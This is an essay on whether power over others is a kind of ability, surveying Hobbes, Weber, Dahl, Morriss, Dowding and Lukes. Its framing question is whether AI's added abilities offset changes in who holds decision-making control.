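# Is power over others a kind of ability? The dispute and what it implies for judging AI's influence

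## Two ways of speaking about power, and the question AI raises

Social and political theorists use the word "power" in two ways. The first, usually called "power-to", is an agent's capacity to bring about outcomes. A woman who knows how to repair her bicycle has the power to get to work tomorrow, whatever anyone else thinks of it. The second, "power-over", is one agent's power with respect to another, classically the capacity to get the other to do what they would not otherwise do. A landlord remarks that he dislikes dogs, and a tenant whose lease ends in the spring gives hers away, though she wanted to keep it. The landlord has power over her, and he had it before he made the remark.

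Theorists disagree about how the two are related. Peter Morriss and Keith Dowding hold that the landlord's power is one more thing he can do, like driving a car or mending a roof. Steven Lukes, Thomas Wartenberg and Mark Haugaard hold, in different forms, that it is a relationship between him and the tenant and has to be studied as one. These positions are called the ability view and the relational view below.

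For a long time, this dispute mattered little outside political theory. AI gives it practical importance, because a technology can increase what people are able to do while also changing who makes decisions. Whether the added abilities make up for that change depends a good deal on what kind of thing power is.

### Where the two ideas come from

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined each kind of power within eleven years. In the better known definition, from Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), a man's power is "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Hobbes counts natural faculties such as strength, prudence and eloquence, and also the instruments that people acquire with them, such as riches, reputation and friends. This definition includes other people as means but does not require an opponent. Hobbes writes that having servants is power and having friends is power, because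 "they are strengths united", and that the greatest human power is that of a commonwealth, in which most men have united their powers in one person by consent.

Hobbes's earlier definition, in *The Elements of Law* (1640), measures a person's power against other people's. He starts from much the same list (faculties of body and mind, riches, places of authority, friendship, good fortune) but then observes that one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's. Power is therefore no more than "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and equal powers, when opposed, destroy each other.

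Hobbes gave no numbers, but a few show how his two definitions differ. Suppose two rivals have means worth 5 and 4, and some years later 10 and 7. By the 1651 definition, both have gained power, and the weaker man can obtain nearly twice as much good as before. By the 1640 definition, the stronger man's power over his rival is the difference between their means, which has grown from 1 to 3. Both descriptions are correct.

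In *The Grammar of Social Power*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2023) reads the two passages as early statements of two rival traditions and notes the irony that one author wrote both. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the tradition that starts from relations between agents its most influential modern wording. His posthumous *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) defines power as the chance that someone who has dealings with others can get his own way "despite resistance", whatever gives him that chance.

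Weber thought this too broad to be of much use in sociology, since almost any personal quality or combination of circumstances might put someone in a position to impose his will. He preferred the narrower notion of *Herrschaft*, which his translators render as "imperative control". It is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it doesn't have imperative control until its managers can give the other banks orders, expect them to obey because they are orders, and supervise the result. Weber added that the transition from one to the other is gradual, just as there are many steps between owing money and debt slavery.

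Power "despite resistance" differs from power-over, though the two are easy to confuse. A homeowner who puts up a fence while the neighbours protest carries out her will despite resistance, but she need not get the neighbours to do anything. Abizadeh argues that theorists since Weber have often conflated the two, and he separates them in his own analysis.

Most later writers quote a formula from the American political scientist Robert Dahl. His 1957 paper *The Concept of Power* starts with a man on a street corner who "commands" all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic left or right when it would have gone straight ahead does have power over the drivers. Dahl's formula is therefore that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B "to do something that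 B would not otherwise do".

Dahl then turns this into a quantity. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A takes a certain step, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not take that step. The amount of A's power over B, for that response and by that means, is

M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl's example is a student named Jones, who has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1 in 100, M is zero, and Dahl has no power over Jones's reading by that means. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. M can also be negative. If a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and this causes the son to go swimming instead, the father has what Dahl calls a curious kind of negative power.

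Dahl restricts the power relation to human beings and human groups for convenience. He accepts that common speech also allows power relations with other things, but thinks people alone give a theorist enough to study. He also makes M independent of what A intends. An analyst who wants to apply the measure to an AI system therefore has to extend it beyond the cases Dahl meant it for, but does not first have to settle whether the system has intentions.

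### What it could mean for one to reduce to the other

Defenders of the ability view often say that power-over reduces to power-to. Abizadeh notes that some of their opponents claim the reverse and hold that all the social power worth studying is power-over. "Reduces" can mean at least three different things here, and the two sides can often misunderstand each other if they don't say which they mean. The example of Dahl and his student is enough to distinguish these meanings.

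The weakest one, which we can call the translation claim, is that every statement about power-over can be rewritten as a statement about ability. For example, "Dahl has power over Jones's holiday reading" becomes "Dahl is able to raise the chance that Jones reads the book from 1% to 99%." The rewrite seems to lose little meaning, and Dahl's formula already contains the words "can get." The word's history also supports the claim. Hanna Pitkin, a political theorist who wrote on the concept in 1972, pointed to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able," as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) recounts.

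Pitkin nevertheless thought that the two phrases express different ideas. In a passage quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (2013), she grants that power over another person is relational, while a power to accomplish something by oneself "is not relational at all". Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, answers that power-to also refers to social relations, so both phrases describe the same category of social facts. That would make it easy to translate either phrase into the other. But if "Dahl can get Jones to read" and "Dahl has power over Jones" describe the same fact, their equivalence does not show which idea is more basic.

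The species claim is that power-over is one kind of ability, the ability to impose one's will on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this position to Amy Allen and, more surprisingly, to Lukes in his later work. In 1974 Lukes had argued against defining power as power-to, because such a definition hides the conflict involved when people exercise power over others. By 2005 he treated power-over as derived from power-to, yet he remained interested in power-over for its own sake. This suggests that the classification settles less than it seems to. A species usually has features that the rest of its genus lacks, so someone can accept that power-over is a kind of ability and still think that studying other abilities reveals little about it.

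A third claim, which might be called the summing claim, is that an analyst can add power-over to all of someone's other abilities and tell from the total whether that person has become more or less powerful. This does not obviously follow from the other two claims. Sight and hearing are both abilities, and every statement about either is a statement about what someone can perceive, but nobody infers that sharper hearing cancels out the loss of an eye. To add abilities together, an analyst needs a common scale and a rate at which a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. Neither rewriting statements about power-over as statements about ability nor classifying power-over as an ability provides such a rate.

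Dahl met this difficulty even when comparing only instances of power-over. He could get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, with a probability close to one. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought one could not say who had more power unless one was ready to treat the two relationships as comparable, because there is no valid way to combine the scope of someone's power, the number of people subject to it and the change in probability "into a single scale". If instances of power-over are this hard to total, a total that also includes abilities such as bicycle repair will hardly be easier. An analyst may still choose weights and compute a figure, which is reasonable for some purposes, but the verdict will then depend partly on the weights.

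It also matters whose abilities go into the total. Dahl's threat clearly adds to what Dahl can do, but Jones's loss is harder to find. Jones can still read the book or leave it unread. He can no longer leave it unread and pass the course. That loss appears only if the list of his abilities includes this combination, not just separate entries for reading, not reading and passing.

Adding up the abilities of both men makes things worse. Many writers describe power-over as zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. *Commoning the governance*, a review of research on how communities manage shared resources, describes the mainstream idea of power this way. If power-over is zero-sum, the combined total for Dahl and Jones stays the same however lopsided their relationship becomes. But it may not be zero-sum in every case. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*,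 allows that power-over can be welcome or beneficial to the people under it. In that case the total may even rise as one man gains more power over the other.

None of this refutes the summing claim. A defender of the ability view might supply a scale and argue for it. But that would take a separate argument, because a theorist can accept that statements about power over others translate into statements about ability, and that such power is a kind of ability, while denying that it can be added to other abilities.

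### The question about AI

Judgements about AI depend on the summing claim more than on either of the others. Someone might point out that people with AI can write software, translate contracts and analyse data that were beyond them a few years ago, and conclude that AI is making people more powerful. This argument infers a net increase in power from a list of gains. If abilities sum, large enough gains outweigh whatever power AI systems, or the companies that run them, acquire over people in the meantime. If abilities do not sum, gains of any size leave open the question of who has power over whom.

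"Human control" here means humans' capacity to decide a given matter, even against opposition from AI systems and those who run them. The phrase "a given matter" follows Dahl, who thought it uninformative to say that A has power over B without saying with respect to what. People may keep control over school curricula but lose it over credit, for example. The condition about opposition comes from Weber, and is included because a capacity to decide that lasts only while nobody objects is a weak form of control. Those who run AI systems are human too, so any claim about human control has to name the humans it concerns, such as a town's voters or a hospital's doctors. Defining control as a capacity leaves the ability view open.

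An example from Dahl shows why it is hard to observe who decides. Whenever the president of a corporation announces a new policy, the top officials comply at once, so he appears to run the company. But the head of the sales department turns out to have proposed every one of those policies to him first. If an AI system replaced the head of sales and made good proposals, the president would announce more policies than before, they would work better, and the officials would still comply with all of them. A list of what the president can get done would show only gains. But whether he still decides company policy depends on what would happen if he wanted a policy that the system had not proposed, or one that the system or its operators opposed, and the list may not include that.

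Replying that the system is only a tool in the president's service does not help much. Weber remarked that rulers and their staffs often appear formally as the servants of those they rule, and that this does nothing to disprove their authority. He was writing about human officials, and an AI system may turn out to be a servant in fact as well as in form, but the formal description doesn't show whether it is.

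If AI lets people do more each year, can they be losing control over the same period, and could an analyst detect this using either the ability view or the relational view? On the ability view, a loss of control has to show up as something people can no longer bring about, and the analyst has to notice it among the many things they have become able to do. On the relational view, the analyst looks for a party that has gained power over people. There may be no such party if the thesis of gradual disempowerment is right that humans could lose influence over society's main systems step by step without any AI seizing power.

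## Morriss and Dowding: power over others as one kind of ability

The political philosopher Peter Morriss gave the ability view its fullest defence in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987, reissued in 2002 with a long new introduction). Much of his case rests on three purposes he thinks people need a concept of power for. The first is practical. Someone who wants a bus stop moved has to know who could move it, and whether she could get it moved herself. The second is moral. Claims about power help to settle who is responsible, because nobody can fairly blame a bystander for failing to save a drowning swimmer he couldn't have saved. The third is to evaluate societies. If the way a society is organised leaves some people unable to feed themselves, that counts against the society, even if no particular person is to blame.

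Abizadeh gives the same three purposes for his own theory, although he counts some things as power that Dowding does not. In each case, people want to know what someone could bring about. They could not learn this from a record of what people have done, since the official may never have moved a bus stop and the bystander did nothing. This is Morriss's main reason for treating power as a capacity.

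### Effecting and affecting

Morriss takes power to be a capacity to effect outcomes, that is, to accomplish them. Affecting an outcome only requires making a difference to it. Abizadeh illustrates the distinction with a case he credits to Morriss's book. A man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a mugger robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery, which would not have happened if he had kept his wallet in his pocket, but it would be odd to say he exercised power over the mugger. The same goes for a would-be leader who orders people to march and gets a loud refusal. She has not got her way, even though she has made them do something they would not otherwise have done, which is enough to satisfy a literal reading of Dahl's formula.

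Abizadeh thinks both cases lack an agent who favoured the outcome he caused. He applies this test at two times. After the event, he asks whether the agent favoured what happened. Before the event, he asks whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. The almsgiver fails the first test but might pass the second. A police officer who wanted to catch a known mugger could flash a wallet on purpose, and would then be using a power that the almsgiver also had but did not want to use.

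The distinction also deals with Dahl's case of negative power, the father whose son goes swimming when asked to mow the lawn. In Morriss's terms, the father affected his son without effecting anything. But if the father notices that his son always does the opposite of what he asks, he can get the lawn mown by asking him to go swimming. The son has not changed, but the father has gained power over him by learning how he responds, so what someone can effect depends partly on what they know. Abizadeh has a similar case, modelled on the Roman comedies of Plautus, in which a master's attempts to treat a slave badly always turn out well for her, until he catches on and starts to choose the opposite of what he wants.

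### The exercise and vehicle fallacies

Morriss adopts the philosopher Anthony Kenny's distinction between a power, its exercise and its vehicle, and he thinks social scientists often mistake one for another.

The exercise fallacy is the mistake of identifying a power with its use. A parked car can still reach 150 kilometres an hour. Likewise, the landlord who dislikes dogs had power over his tenant before he mentioned them, and he would have had it even if he had never done so. Dowding agrees, and in an interview with Zan Boag for *New Philosopher* he calls power dispositional, "something that you can have without using". By 2005 Lukes had also accepted this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling power "a potentiality, not an actuality".

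Not everyone accepts it. According to the encyclopedia, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young followed Michel Foucault in holding that power exists only in action. She was arguing against the idea that power is a kind of stuff that people possess in greater or lesser amounts and that a society could distribute more fairly. Morriss also denies that power is stuff, but on his view Young's alternative is mistaken too. If power existed only in action, a dictator would have none while asleep, and it would be hard to explain why his subjects are still cautious at night.

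The vehicle of a power is whatever gives its owner that power. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but this power is not itself an ingredient of whisky, as alcohol is. The vehicle fallacy is to treat a power and its vehicle as the same thing. In politics, vehicles include money, votes, weapons and offices. Counting them is not enough to establish what their owner can do, since a general with 10,000 soldiers and no ships may be unable to do anything to an island. Analysts are tempted to stop at counting them because vehicles are much easier to count than powers.

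The two main defenders of the ability view disagree on this point. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that reducing power to resources is not a fallacy if the analyst measures the resources relationally. The power of money, for example, depends on how much other people have. Suppose a collector brings £1,000 to an auction and the only other bidder brings £500. The collector can get the painting she wants. A year later she brings £2,000 to a similar auction, but her rival brings £3,000. She can no longer get a painting that her rival also wants, even though her money has doubled. An analyst who counted only her money, rather than comparing it with her rival's, would mistake this loss of power for a gain. Dowding concludes that strategic considerations, meaning how other people's choices and resources affect one's own, are part of the concept of power.

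This seems right about auctions, but Morriss's warning still partly holds. If the collector goes to a shop with fixed prices instead, her £2,000 buys twice as much as before, whatever her rival has. Relative wealth matters for some outcomes and absolute wealth for others, so an analyst has to specify the outcome before deciding how to measure the resource.

### Ability and ableness

"Can" has two senses, and the difference matters a good deal for politics. Morriss points out that poor people have the ability to eat caviar, since their teeth and digestion are fine, but they can't eat it because they can't afford it. He uses "ability" for what someone could do if certain conditions held, and "ableness" for what someone can do in the conditions that actually hold.

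*Power to and power over* explains in a note that ability and ableness are both potential, so the distinction between them is different from the one between potential power and power in use. Ability covers all the outcomes someone could bring about if certain conditions occurred, and ableness covers the narrower set they could bring about as things stand. A rich man who has never tasted caviar still has the ableness to eat it.

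Ableness lets the ability view take in a great deal of social context. The landlord's ableness to make his tenant give up her dog depends on her lease, on eviction law and on how many other flats she could afford. If the city builds 500 cheap flats nearby, he may lose that ableness although nothing about him has changed. What a person is able to do in Morriss's sense can depend on the whole society around them, so it would be unfair to accuse him of treating power as a private possession.

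Whether an analyst should look at ability or ableness depends on the purpose. To decide whether to blame a bystander for not rescuing someone, an analyst asks about his ableness, because a champion swimmer locked in a shed could not have saved anyone. A critic of society often wants to know about both, since the gap between what people have the ability to do and what they are able to do may come from social arrangements that could be different.

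### Outcome power and social power

Dowding came to the ability view from rational choice theory, which explains social outcomes by the choices people make in pursuit of their aims, given their constraints. Dowding's *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991) treats power as a bargaining game and assesses the players' power by the resources they have access to. Later writers often repeat two of its definitions, which *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) quotes. Outcome power is "the ability of an actor to bring about or help bring about outcomes". Social power is "the ability of an actor deliberately to change the incentive structure of another actor", or of several, and thereby bring about or help bring about outcomes.

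Someone's incentive structure consists of the benefits and drawbacks they attach to their options. Threats, offers, commands and new information all change it. When the landlord lets his tenant know that he dislikes dogs, he adds a drawback to keeping hers, because she now has a worse chance of staying in the flat if she does.

Dowding's definitions make social power a subset of outcome power. Both are abilities to bring about outcomes, but social power is the ability to do so by changing what other people have reason to do. Similarly, the ability to travel by bicycle is part of the ability to travel. Anyone who has social power therefore has outcome power, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a woman who can repair her bicycle can get to work without changing what anyone else has reason to do.

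The phrase "help bring about" in the definitions means that people can have power over outcomes they could never achieve alone, such as when six people carry a piano. Dowding holds that social power always depends on a coalition of mutual or allied interests. The word "deliberately" excludes unintended changes to people's incentives. If a film star moves to a village and the rents go up, her arrival changes the incentives of everyone who lives there, but she has not exercised social power over them.

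In his 1996 book *Power*, Dowding offered another definition, which he admitted was clumsy. He defined an actor's power as the probability that she gets what she wants if she acts, across "all possible worlds which are the same as the actual one" except for what everybody else prefers. This definition holds the actor's resources and the rules fixed, and varies how friendly or hostile other people are.

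For example, a committee of three decides by majority vote, and one member, Ruth, wants a motion to pass. Her two colleagues may both want it, both oppose it, or be split in either of two ways, so there are four possible worlds.

| What her two colleagues want | Result if Ruth votes for the motion | Result if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both want the motion | Passes | Passes |
| Only the first wants it | Passes | Fails |
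| Only the second wants it | Passes | Fails |
| Neither wants it | Fails | Fails |

If we also assume that the four worlds are equally likely, Ruth's power is 3/4, because she gets what she wants in three of them when she acts. Her power is the same whichever world she actually lives in. Brian Barry, the political philosopher whose work Dowding was developing, would instead count the worlds where her vote makes a difference, which are two of the four. In the top row, she gets her motion whether she votes or not, and Barry and Dowding call that luck.

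Suppose that Ruth's colleagues always vote together, so her vote never changes the result. The rules still give her as much power as they give each of the others, and Dowding's figure is still 3/4, because it deliberately ignores what her colleagues are like. But as things stand, she can't decide anything. In this respect, Dowding's definition is closer to Morriss's ability than to his ableness. Someone designing the committee's constitution might reasonably want Dowding's figure, but someone trying to get a motion passed next week would do better to ask about ableness.

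### The argument in steps

Neither Morriss nor Dowding needs any of these refinements to argue that power over other people is an ability. The argument is short:

1. A has power over B with respect to x when A can bring it about that B does x.
2. B's doing x is an outcome.
3. So when A has power over B with respect to x, there is an outcome that A can bring about.
4. A capacity to bring about an outcome is an ability.
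5. So A's power over B with respect to x is an ability of A's.

Let A be the landlord, B the tenant and x the tenant's giving away her dog. The landlord has power over her in this matter because he can get her to give the dog away. He does this with a remark that he dislikes dogs and a lease that ends in the spring. Her giving the dog away is an event he can bring about, just as he can stop the roof leaking with a ladder and some tiles, though the means are very different.

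The first step comes from writers who oppose the conclusion, so its opponents can't easily call that step rigged. Dahl defines A's power over B by what A "can get" B to do. He adds that B would not otherwise have done it, but this only narrows the range of outcomes. If getting someone to do something is an ability, so is getting them to do something they would not otherwise have done. Weber's condition "despite resistance" doesn't change this, because doing something against opposition is still doing it.

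Power over someone takes two people, but this is no objection to calling it an ability, because an ability can belong to one person and still require another. We say that someone can lend money or win at chess, though lending requires a borrower and winning requires an opponent. The second person is part of the description of what the agent can do.

The second and fourth steps are hard to deny, so any serious objection has to target the first, and it depends on how we read the word "when". On a weak reading, the first step is only the claim that power-over and a certain ability are always found together, and the conclusion does not follow from that. Every animal with a heart may also have kidneys, but hearts are not kidneys. The conclusion follows only if the first step is a claim about what power over a person consists in. A defender of the ability view can support this stronger reading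 by challenging opponents to name what more there is to a landlord's power over his tenant once we have listed everything he can get her to do, by what means, at what cost to himself and under which conditions.

Lukes, Wartenberg and Haugaard offer different and serious answers to this challenge. But the challenge is fair, and the burden of proof is on them. If the argument succeeds, it establishes the translation claim and the species claim, but not the summing claim.

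Dowding would probably not want to rely too much on the first step as a definition. He told Boag that he doesn't really have a definition of power, and that scientists defined energy only after examining certain phenomena. He is happy to adopt a definition for a particular analysis without claiming that it holds everywhere. Pansardi reports that the 2019 edition of *Rational Choice and Political Power* goes further, arguing that we don't need a formal definition of power and relying on the notion of power resources. She replies that we do need a concept of power. Morriss would presumably agree, since a theorist who works with resources alone needs some way of knowing what they are resources for.

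Dowding is more confident in *Power*, an article with the same title as his 1996 book. He argues that power is neither vague nor incoherent. People sometimes use one word for two different things, and the remedy is to give each its own label, such as "power₁" and "power₂". "Outcome power" and "social power" are already such labels. On this approach, the argument in steps is sound for anyone who uses "power over" as the first step describes. Someone who uses the phrase differently is not mistaken but has to say what they mean by it.

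### What an analyst gains

On the ability view, a person can have power without using it or wanting it. Abizadeh mentions John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill could refuse to use it, but he could not get rid of it without a change in the law. On the ability view he still had it, because he could have had his way if he had wanted to. An analyst who looked only at how the Mills lived together might miss it.

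The view also leaves open whether power over others is bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lukes held in 1974 that one person exercises power over another by acting on them in a way that goes against their interests. By that definition, a teacher who gets a reluctant class to learn to read has no power over the children, because reading is good for them. By 2005 Lukes had partly changed his mind, and *Power to and power over* notes that he now allowed for power-over that benefits the people subject to it, or at least does them no harm. Morriss and Dowding need no such revision, because they can first establish what the teacher can get the class to do and then discuss whether she ought to be able to.

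Dowding thinks this order is an advantage in political argument. If theorists keep moral judgement out of their definitions as far as they can, they will argue about their moral disagreements openly rather than through a dispute about a word. Lukes and Haglund don't believe anyone can keep moral judgement out. They argue that every conception of power is normatively loaded, including those offered as purely analytic, and that Dowding's is no less loaded than the rest. They have a point about the word "deliberately" in his definition, which excludes people who change others' incentives without setting out to. An analyst who follows Dowding will find fewer powerful people than one who doesn't. But this objection applies to only one clause in one definition. An ability theorist could delete the word, and power over others would still be an ability.

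Another advantage is that ability claims can be tested, at least in principle, by asking what would happen if the agent tried. To find out whether the landlord has this power, one could compare his tenant with others in the same building who have long leases. If those tenants hear the same remark and keep their dogs, his power comes from the lease and extends only to people whose leases end soon. This test doesn't require knowing what the landlord is thinking or deciding what is good for the tenant.

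A well-known weakness of such tests is that the attempt may itself change the conditions. Suppose the tenant's brother would hire a lawyer as soon as the landlord pressured her, and the lawyer would win. If the landlord tried to make her give up the dog, he would fail. Does he have power over her as long as he doesn't try?

In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Dowding answers the general problem by observing that every disposition holds relative to certain conditions. When people call an object fragile, they have in mind the temperatures at which they normally handle it. If an outside agent intervenes only sometimes, the analyst should find out when and add that condition, such as wet Tuesdays, to the description. If there is no pattern, the analyst treats the interventions as random and works with probabilities. On this approach, the landlord can make the tenant give up the dog while her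 brother is abroad but not when he is at home. This answer is more informative than a yes or a no, but the analyst has to know about the brother to give it.

Morriss adds a more technical advantage, which concerns combinations. Suppose a buyer has £10,000 and two sellers each want £8,000 for a car. She can get either seller to part with a car, but not both. An analyst who records her power over each seller separately will exaggerate what she can do. An analyst who records her abilities can simply write that she can get either car but not the pair. Morriss argues that this is harder to express in terms of power-over, because it isn't clear how much power she has over the second seller when it depends on what she does with the first. An analyst needs the same kind of entry to record what Dahl's threat took away from his student Jones.

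### Morriss's criticism of Lukes

When Lukes reissued *Power: A Radical View* in 2005, he conceded that the original book's concept of power was flawed but still defended the position he had built on it. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the concept of power*, agrees that the concept was flawed and argues that conceding this undermines Lukes's case.

Morriss's theory suggests two objections he would make to Lukes's 1974 definition. First, the definition covers only the exercise of power, so it leaves out power that A has but doesn't use. Second, it defines power in terms of affecting B, and people can harm each other's interests without accomplishing anything. A driver who falls asleep and causes a pile-up harms many people, but this doesn't show that he is powerful. Lukes could correct both faults by redefining power as a capacity. But his original argument was about how some people harm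 the interests of others, and a theory of what agents are able to do does not automatically support the same conclusions.

Morriss ends by suggesting that Lukes can save his argument if he realises that he is not using a concept of power at all. This would be only a limited victory for the ability view. If Lukes has been studying something other than power, that subject remains under another name, and the argument in steps, which is about power, has not shown that it is an ability.

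## Lukes, Wartenberg and Haugaard: power over others as a relationship

Defenders of the ability view ask what more there is to the landlord's power once we have listed everything he can get his tenant to do. Lukes would ask how the tenant came to want what she wants, and whether the result is bad for her. Wartenberg would point to third parties, such as other landlords who won't let to anyone without a reference. Haugaard doubts that the question has one right answer, because he thinks people use the word "power" for a family of things. The three disagree with one another, and Lukes and Haugaard accept much of the ability view, though writers often group all three as relational theorists.

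### Lukes on decisions, agendas and wants

Lukes wrote *Power: A Radical View* in 1974 as part of a dispute about American politics. In the 1950s, C. Wright Mills had argued that a small elite ran the United States, and Floyd Hunter had made a similar claim about one of its cities. Dahl objected that neither had tested the idea against particular decisions, and he then did so in New Haven. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he looked at urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and recorded whose proposals went through, whose failed and who vetoed them. He judged the people with the largest share of successes to be the most influential. These were different people in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

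Lukes calls this the one-dimensional view of power. The method would have found an elite in a city where one group kept winning, so he doesn't think it was rigged, but it only counts issues that people openly fight over. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had already noticed that people can also use power to keep an issue from coming up. In their study of Baltimore, the mayor and business leaders used appointments and task forces on poverty to keep black residents' demands from becoming a political threat. Lukes calls their approach, which covers both decisions and agendas, the two-dimensional view. He thinks it is an advance, but Bachrach and Baratz still required a grievance that a researcher could find. If nobody seemed to have one, they presumed that everybody agreed.

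Lukes adds a third dimension for cases in which people have no grievance because power has shaped what they want. He asks whether it isn't "the supreme exercise of power" to get others to have the desires you want them to have. The landlord might win a vote on whether to allow dogs in his building, or keep the tenants' meeting from discussing them. In the third dimension, the tenants might come to believe, with his encouragement, that decent people don't keep dogs in flats, and they would then comply without a vote or complaint.

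One of Lukes's examples is John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian women, in which power led women to regard their position as natural and even to value it, without recognising where these beliefs and desires came from. A researcher who used Dahl's method on a Victorian marriage might find hardly any disagreements to score. One who looked for suppressed grievances might not find those either, and would then have to presume that husband and wife agreed.

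One worry is that a researcher can find this kind of power anywhere. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, pointed out that infinitely many things fail to happen in a city. An outsider who picks out the ones he thinks people should have wanted is likely to prejudice his results. The anthropologist James Scott argued that dominated people are always resisting, often covertly, so those who seem content may just be cautious. Lukes accepts that covert resistance is important but thinks it very unlikely to account for every case. He replies to Polsby that the difficulty of showing that someone exercised power doesn't prove that nobody did. But he accepts that anyone who claims that A's power kept B quiet has to give grounds for thinking that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and identify the mechanism.

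His model for doing this is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in American cities. Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana with equally polluted air and similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed the delay to Gary's strong party organisation and its single dominant employer, US Steel, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. East Chicago's earlier action provides some evidence of what Gary might have done otherwise, which Polsby thought nobody could supply.

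This is good evidence that power can keep an issue off the agenda, though it comes from only two cities and Gary's party organisation may account for part of the delay. It is weaker evidence that power shapes wants, because people in Gary may have hated the smoke for all those thirteen years and thought it pointless or risky to complain. Lukes himself places the study on the border between the two-dimensional and three-dimensional views.

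Even when pressure is open, it can be hard to establish what would have happened without it. Lukes describes a case in which two people act at the same time, and either person's action would be enough to change B's conduct. Neither makes a difference to the result, yet he thinks both have exercised power in what he calls the "operative" sense. Such cases are a problem for Dahl's measure. Suppose Dahl and a colleague both threaten to fail Jones, and the chance that he reads the book is 99 in 100 whether he receives one threat or both. Given the colleague's threat, Dahl's adds 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, and the colleague's likewise adds nothing to Dahl's. An analyst who scored the two men separately would conclude that neither had any power over Jones, even though he is reading only because of their threats.

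### Power and the interests of the person subject to it

In 1974, Lukes treated the three views as interpretations of a single concept. He wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B "in a manner contrary to B's ...". The views differ over what interests are. For Dahl and his allies, people's interests are the policies they openly favour. Bachrach and Baratz add people's grievances. Lukes also includes what people would want if they could choose for themselves, which he calls their real interests.

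The phrase "real interests" makes many readers uneasy, because it seems to let a theorist tell contented people that they are mistaken about their own lives. Lukes tries to guard against this by leaving it to B to identify B's interests under conditions of relative autonomy, and in particular independently of A's power, for instance through democratic participation. This makes claims about real interests refutable in principle. If Victorian wives had gained incomes, votes and the right to leave, and had then freely chosen the same arrangements, that would have counted against the claim that these arrangements harmed their interests. But people rarely choose completely independently of those who have had power over them, so the test will seldom give a clear result.

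The 1974 definition offers an answer to the ability theorist's challenge. An analyst who listed everything the landlord can get his tenant to do would still have to study the tenant to learn whether any of it is bad for her.

But the definition excludes too much, such as a teacher's power over the reluctant class she teaches to read. The philosopher of education Clifton Tanabe (1998), in *Social Power and Education*, gives the similar example of a mother who forces her sick child to take his medicine. Nicholas Burbules, who had built a theory of power in education on Lukes's definition, suggested that the mother's interests and the child's long-term interests do not conflict. Tanabe replies that her action still conflicts with the child's short-term interest in not tasting the medicine. Whether the same act counts as power would then depend on whether one considers the child's short-term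 or long-term interests.

Lukes had anticipated this kind of case and considered two responses. He could say that the mother has short-term power over the child, which ends when the child recognises his real interests. Or he could say that everyone has a real interest in their own autonomy, so that controlling people who resist can never be in their real interests. He saw that tyrants might welcome the short-term account, since they often claim that their subjects will be grateful later. The appeal to autonomy would make almost all influence count as power. Lukes found that appeal attractive but leaned towards the short-term account, and hoped that his test for real interests would prevent its abuse.

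### What Lukes conceded in 2005

The second edition makes this choice unnecessary. On page 12, Lukes calls his old definition a mistake. He says that power is a capacity, that its owner may never need to use it, and that people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others. Domination, which was the real subject of the 1974 book, is only one species of power. On page 64 he adds that the book dealt only with pairs of actors and treated each as having a unified set of interests. Even a marriage may not fit this description, since one spouse can dominate the other on some matters while their interests don't conflict on others. On page 65 he gives the definition he now prefers, which is that power is agents' abilities to bring about significant effects, specifically by furthering their own interests or affecting those of others for better or worse.

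In the second edition, Lukes also describes power-over and power-to as two variants of one general concept and makes power-over "a sub-species" of power-to (p. 69). He repeats the point in Spinoza's Latin terms, calling *potestas* a "sub-concept or version" of *potentia* (p. 74). *Potentia* is the power of things and people to exist and act, and *potestas* is the power that someone has when another person is in their power. He then defines *potestas* as the ability to have others in your power by constraining their choices and thereby securing their compliance. In 2005, then, Lukes agrees with Morriss and Dowding on the species claim.

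This reversal is smaller than it looks. When Lukes complained in 1974 that theorists of power-to lose sight of conflict, he was writing about Talcott Parsons and Hannah Arendt. Parsons tied power to legitimate decisions in pursuit of collective goals and denied that a mere threat should count as power. Arendt defined power as the human ability to act in concert and contrasted it with violence. By either definition, a mugger with a knife has no power over his victim, and Lukes had good reason to object to this. On the ability view, the mugger does have power, because he can get the victim to hand over a wallet, so Lukes's complaint never applied to Morriss or Dowding.

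The revised account also covers the case of the mother with the medicine. On pages 83 to 85, Lukes follows Wartenberg in distinguishing domination from power that benefits the people subject to it. His examples include seat-belt laws, teaching, therapy, conducting an orchestra and coaching a team. The players comply with the conductor, and her decisions restrict what they play, but she doesn't dominate them as long as she doesn't stop them from living as their "own nature and judgment dictate". Spinoza's phrase is vague, and Lukes admits that some cases could go either way. He suggests that perhaps people who refuse to wear seat belts are being dominated and the domination is justified.

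He still needs other people's interests to decide how much power someone has. He thinks a judge who can pass a death sentence has more power than one who can choose from a wider range of lesser sentences, though counting the sentences would give the opposite answer. To rank the two judges, we have to consider how much each sentence matters to the people who might receive it, which involves value judgements. A defender of the summing claim could accept this and use people's interests as weights. But then the total no longer describes only what the judges can do, and people who disagree about interests will get different totals.

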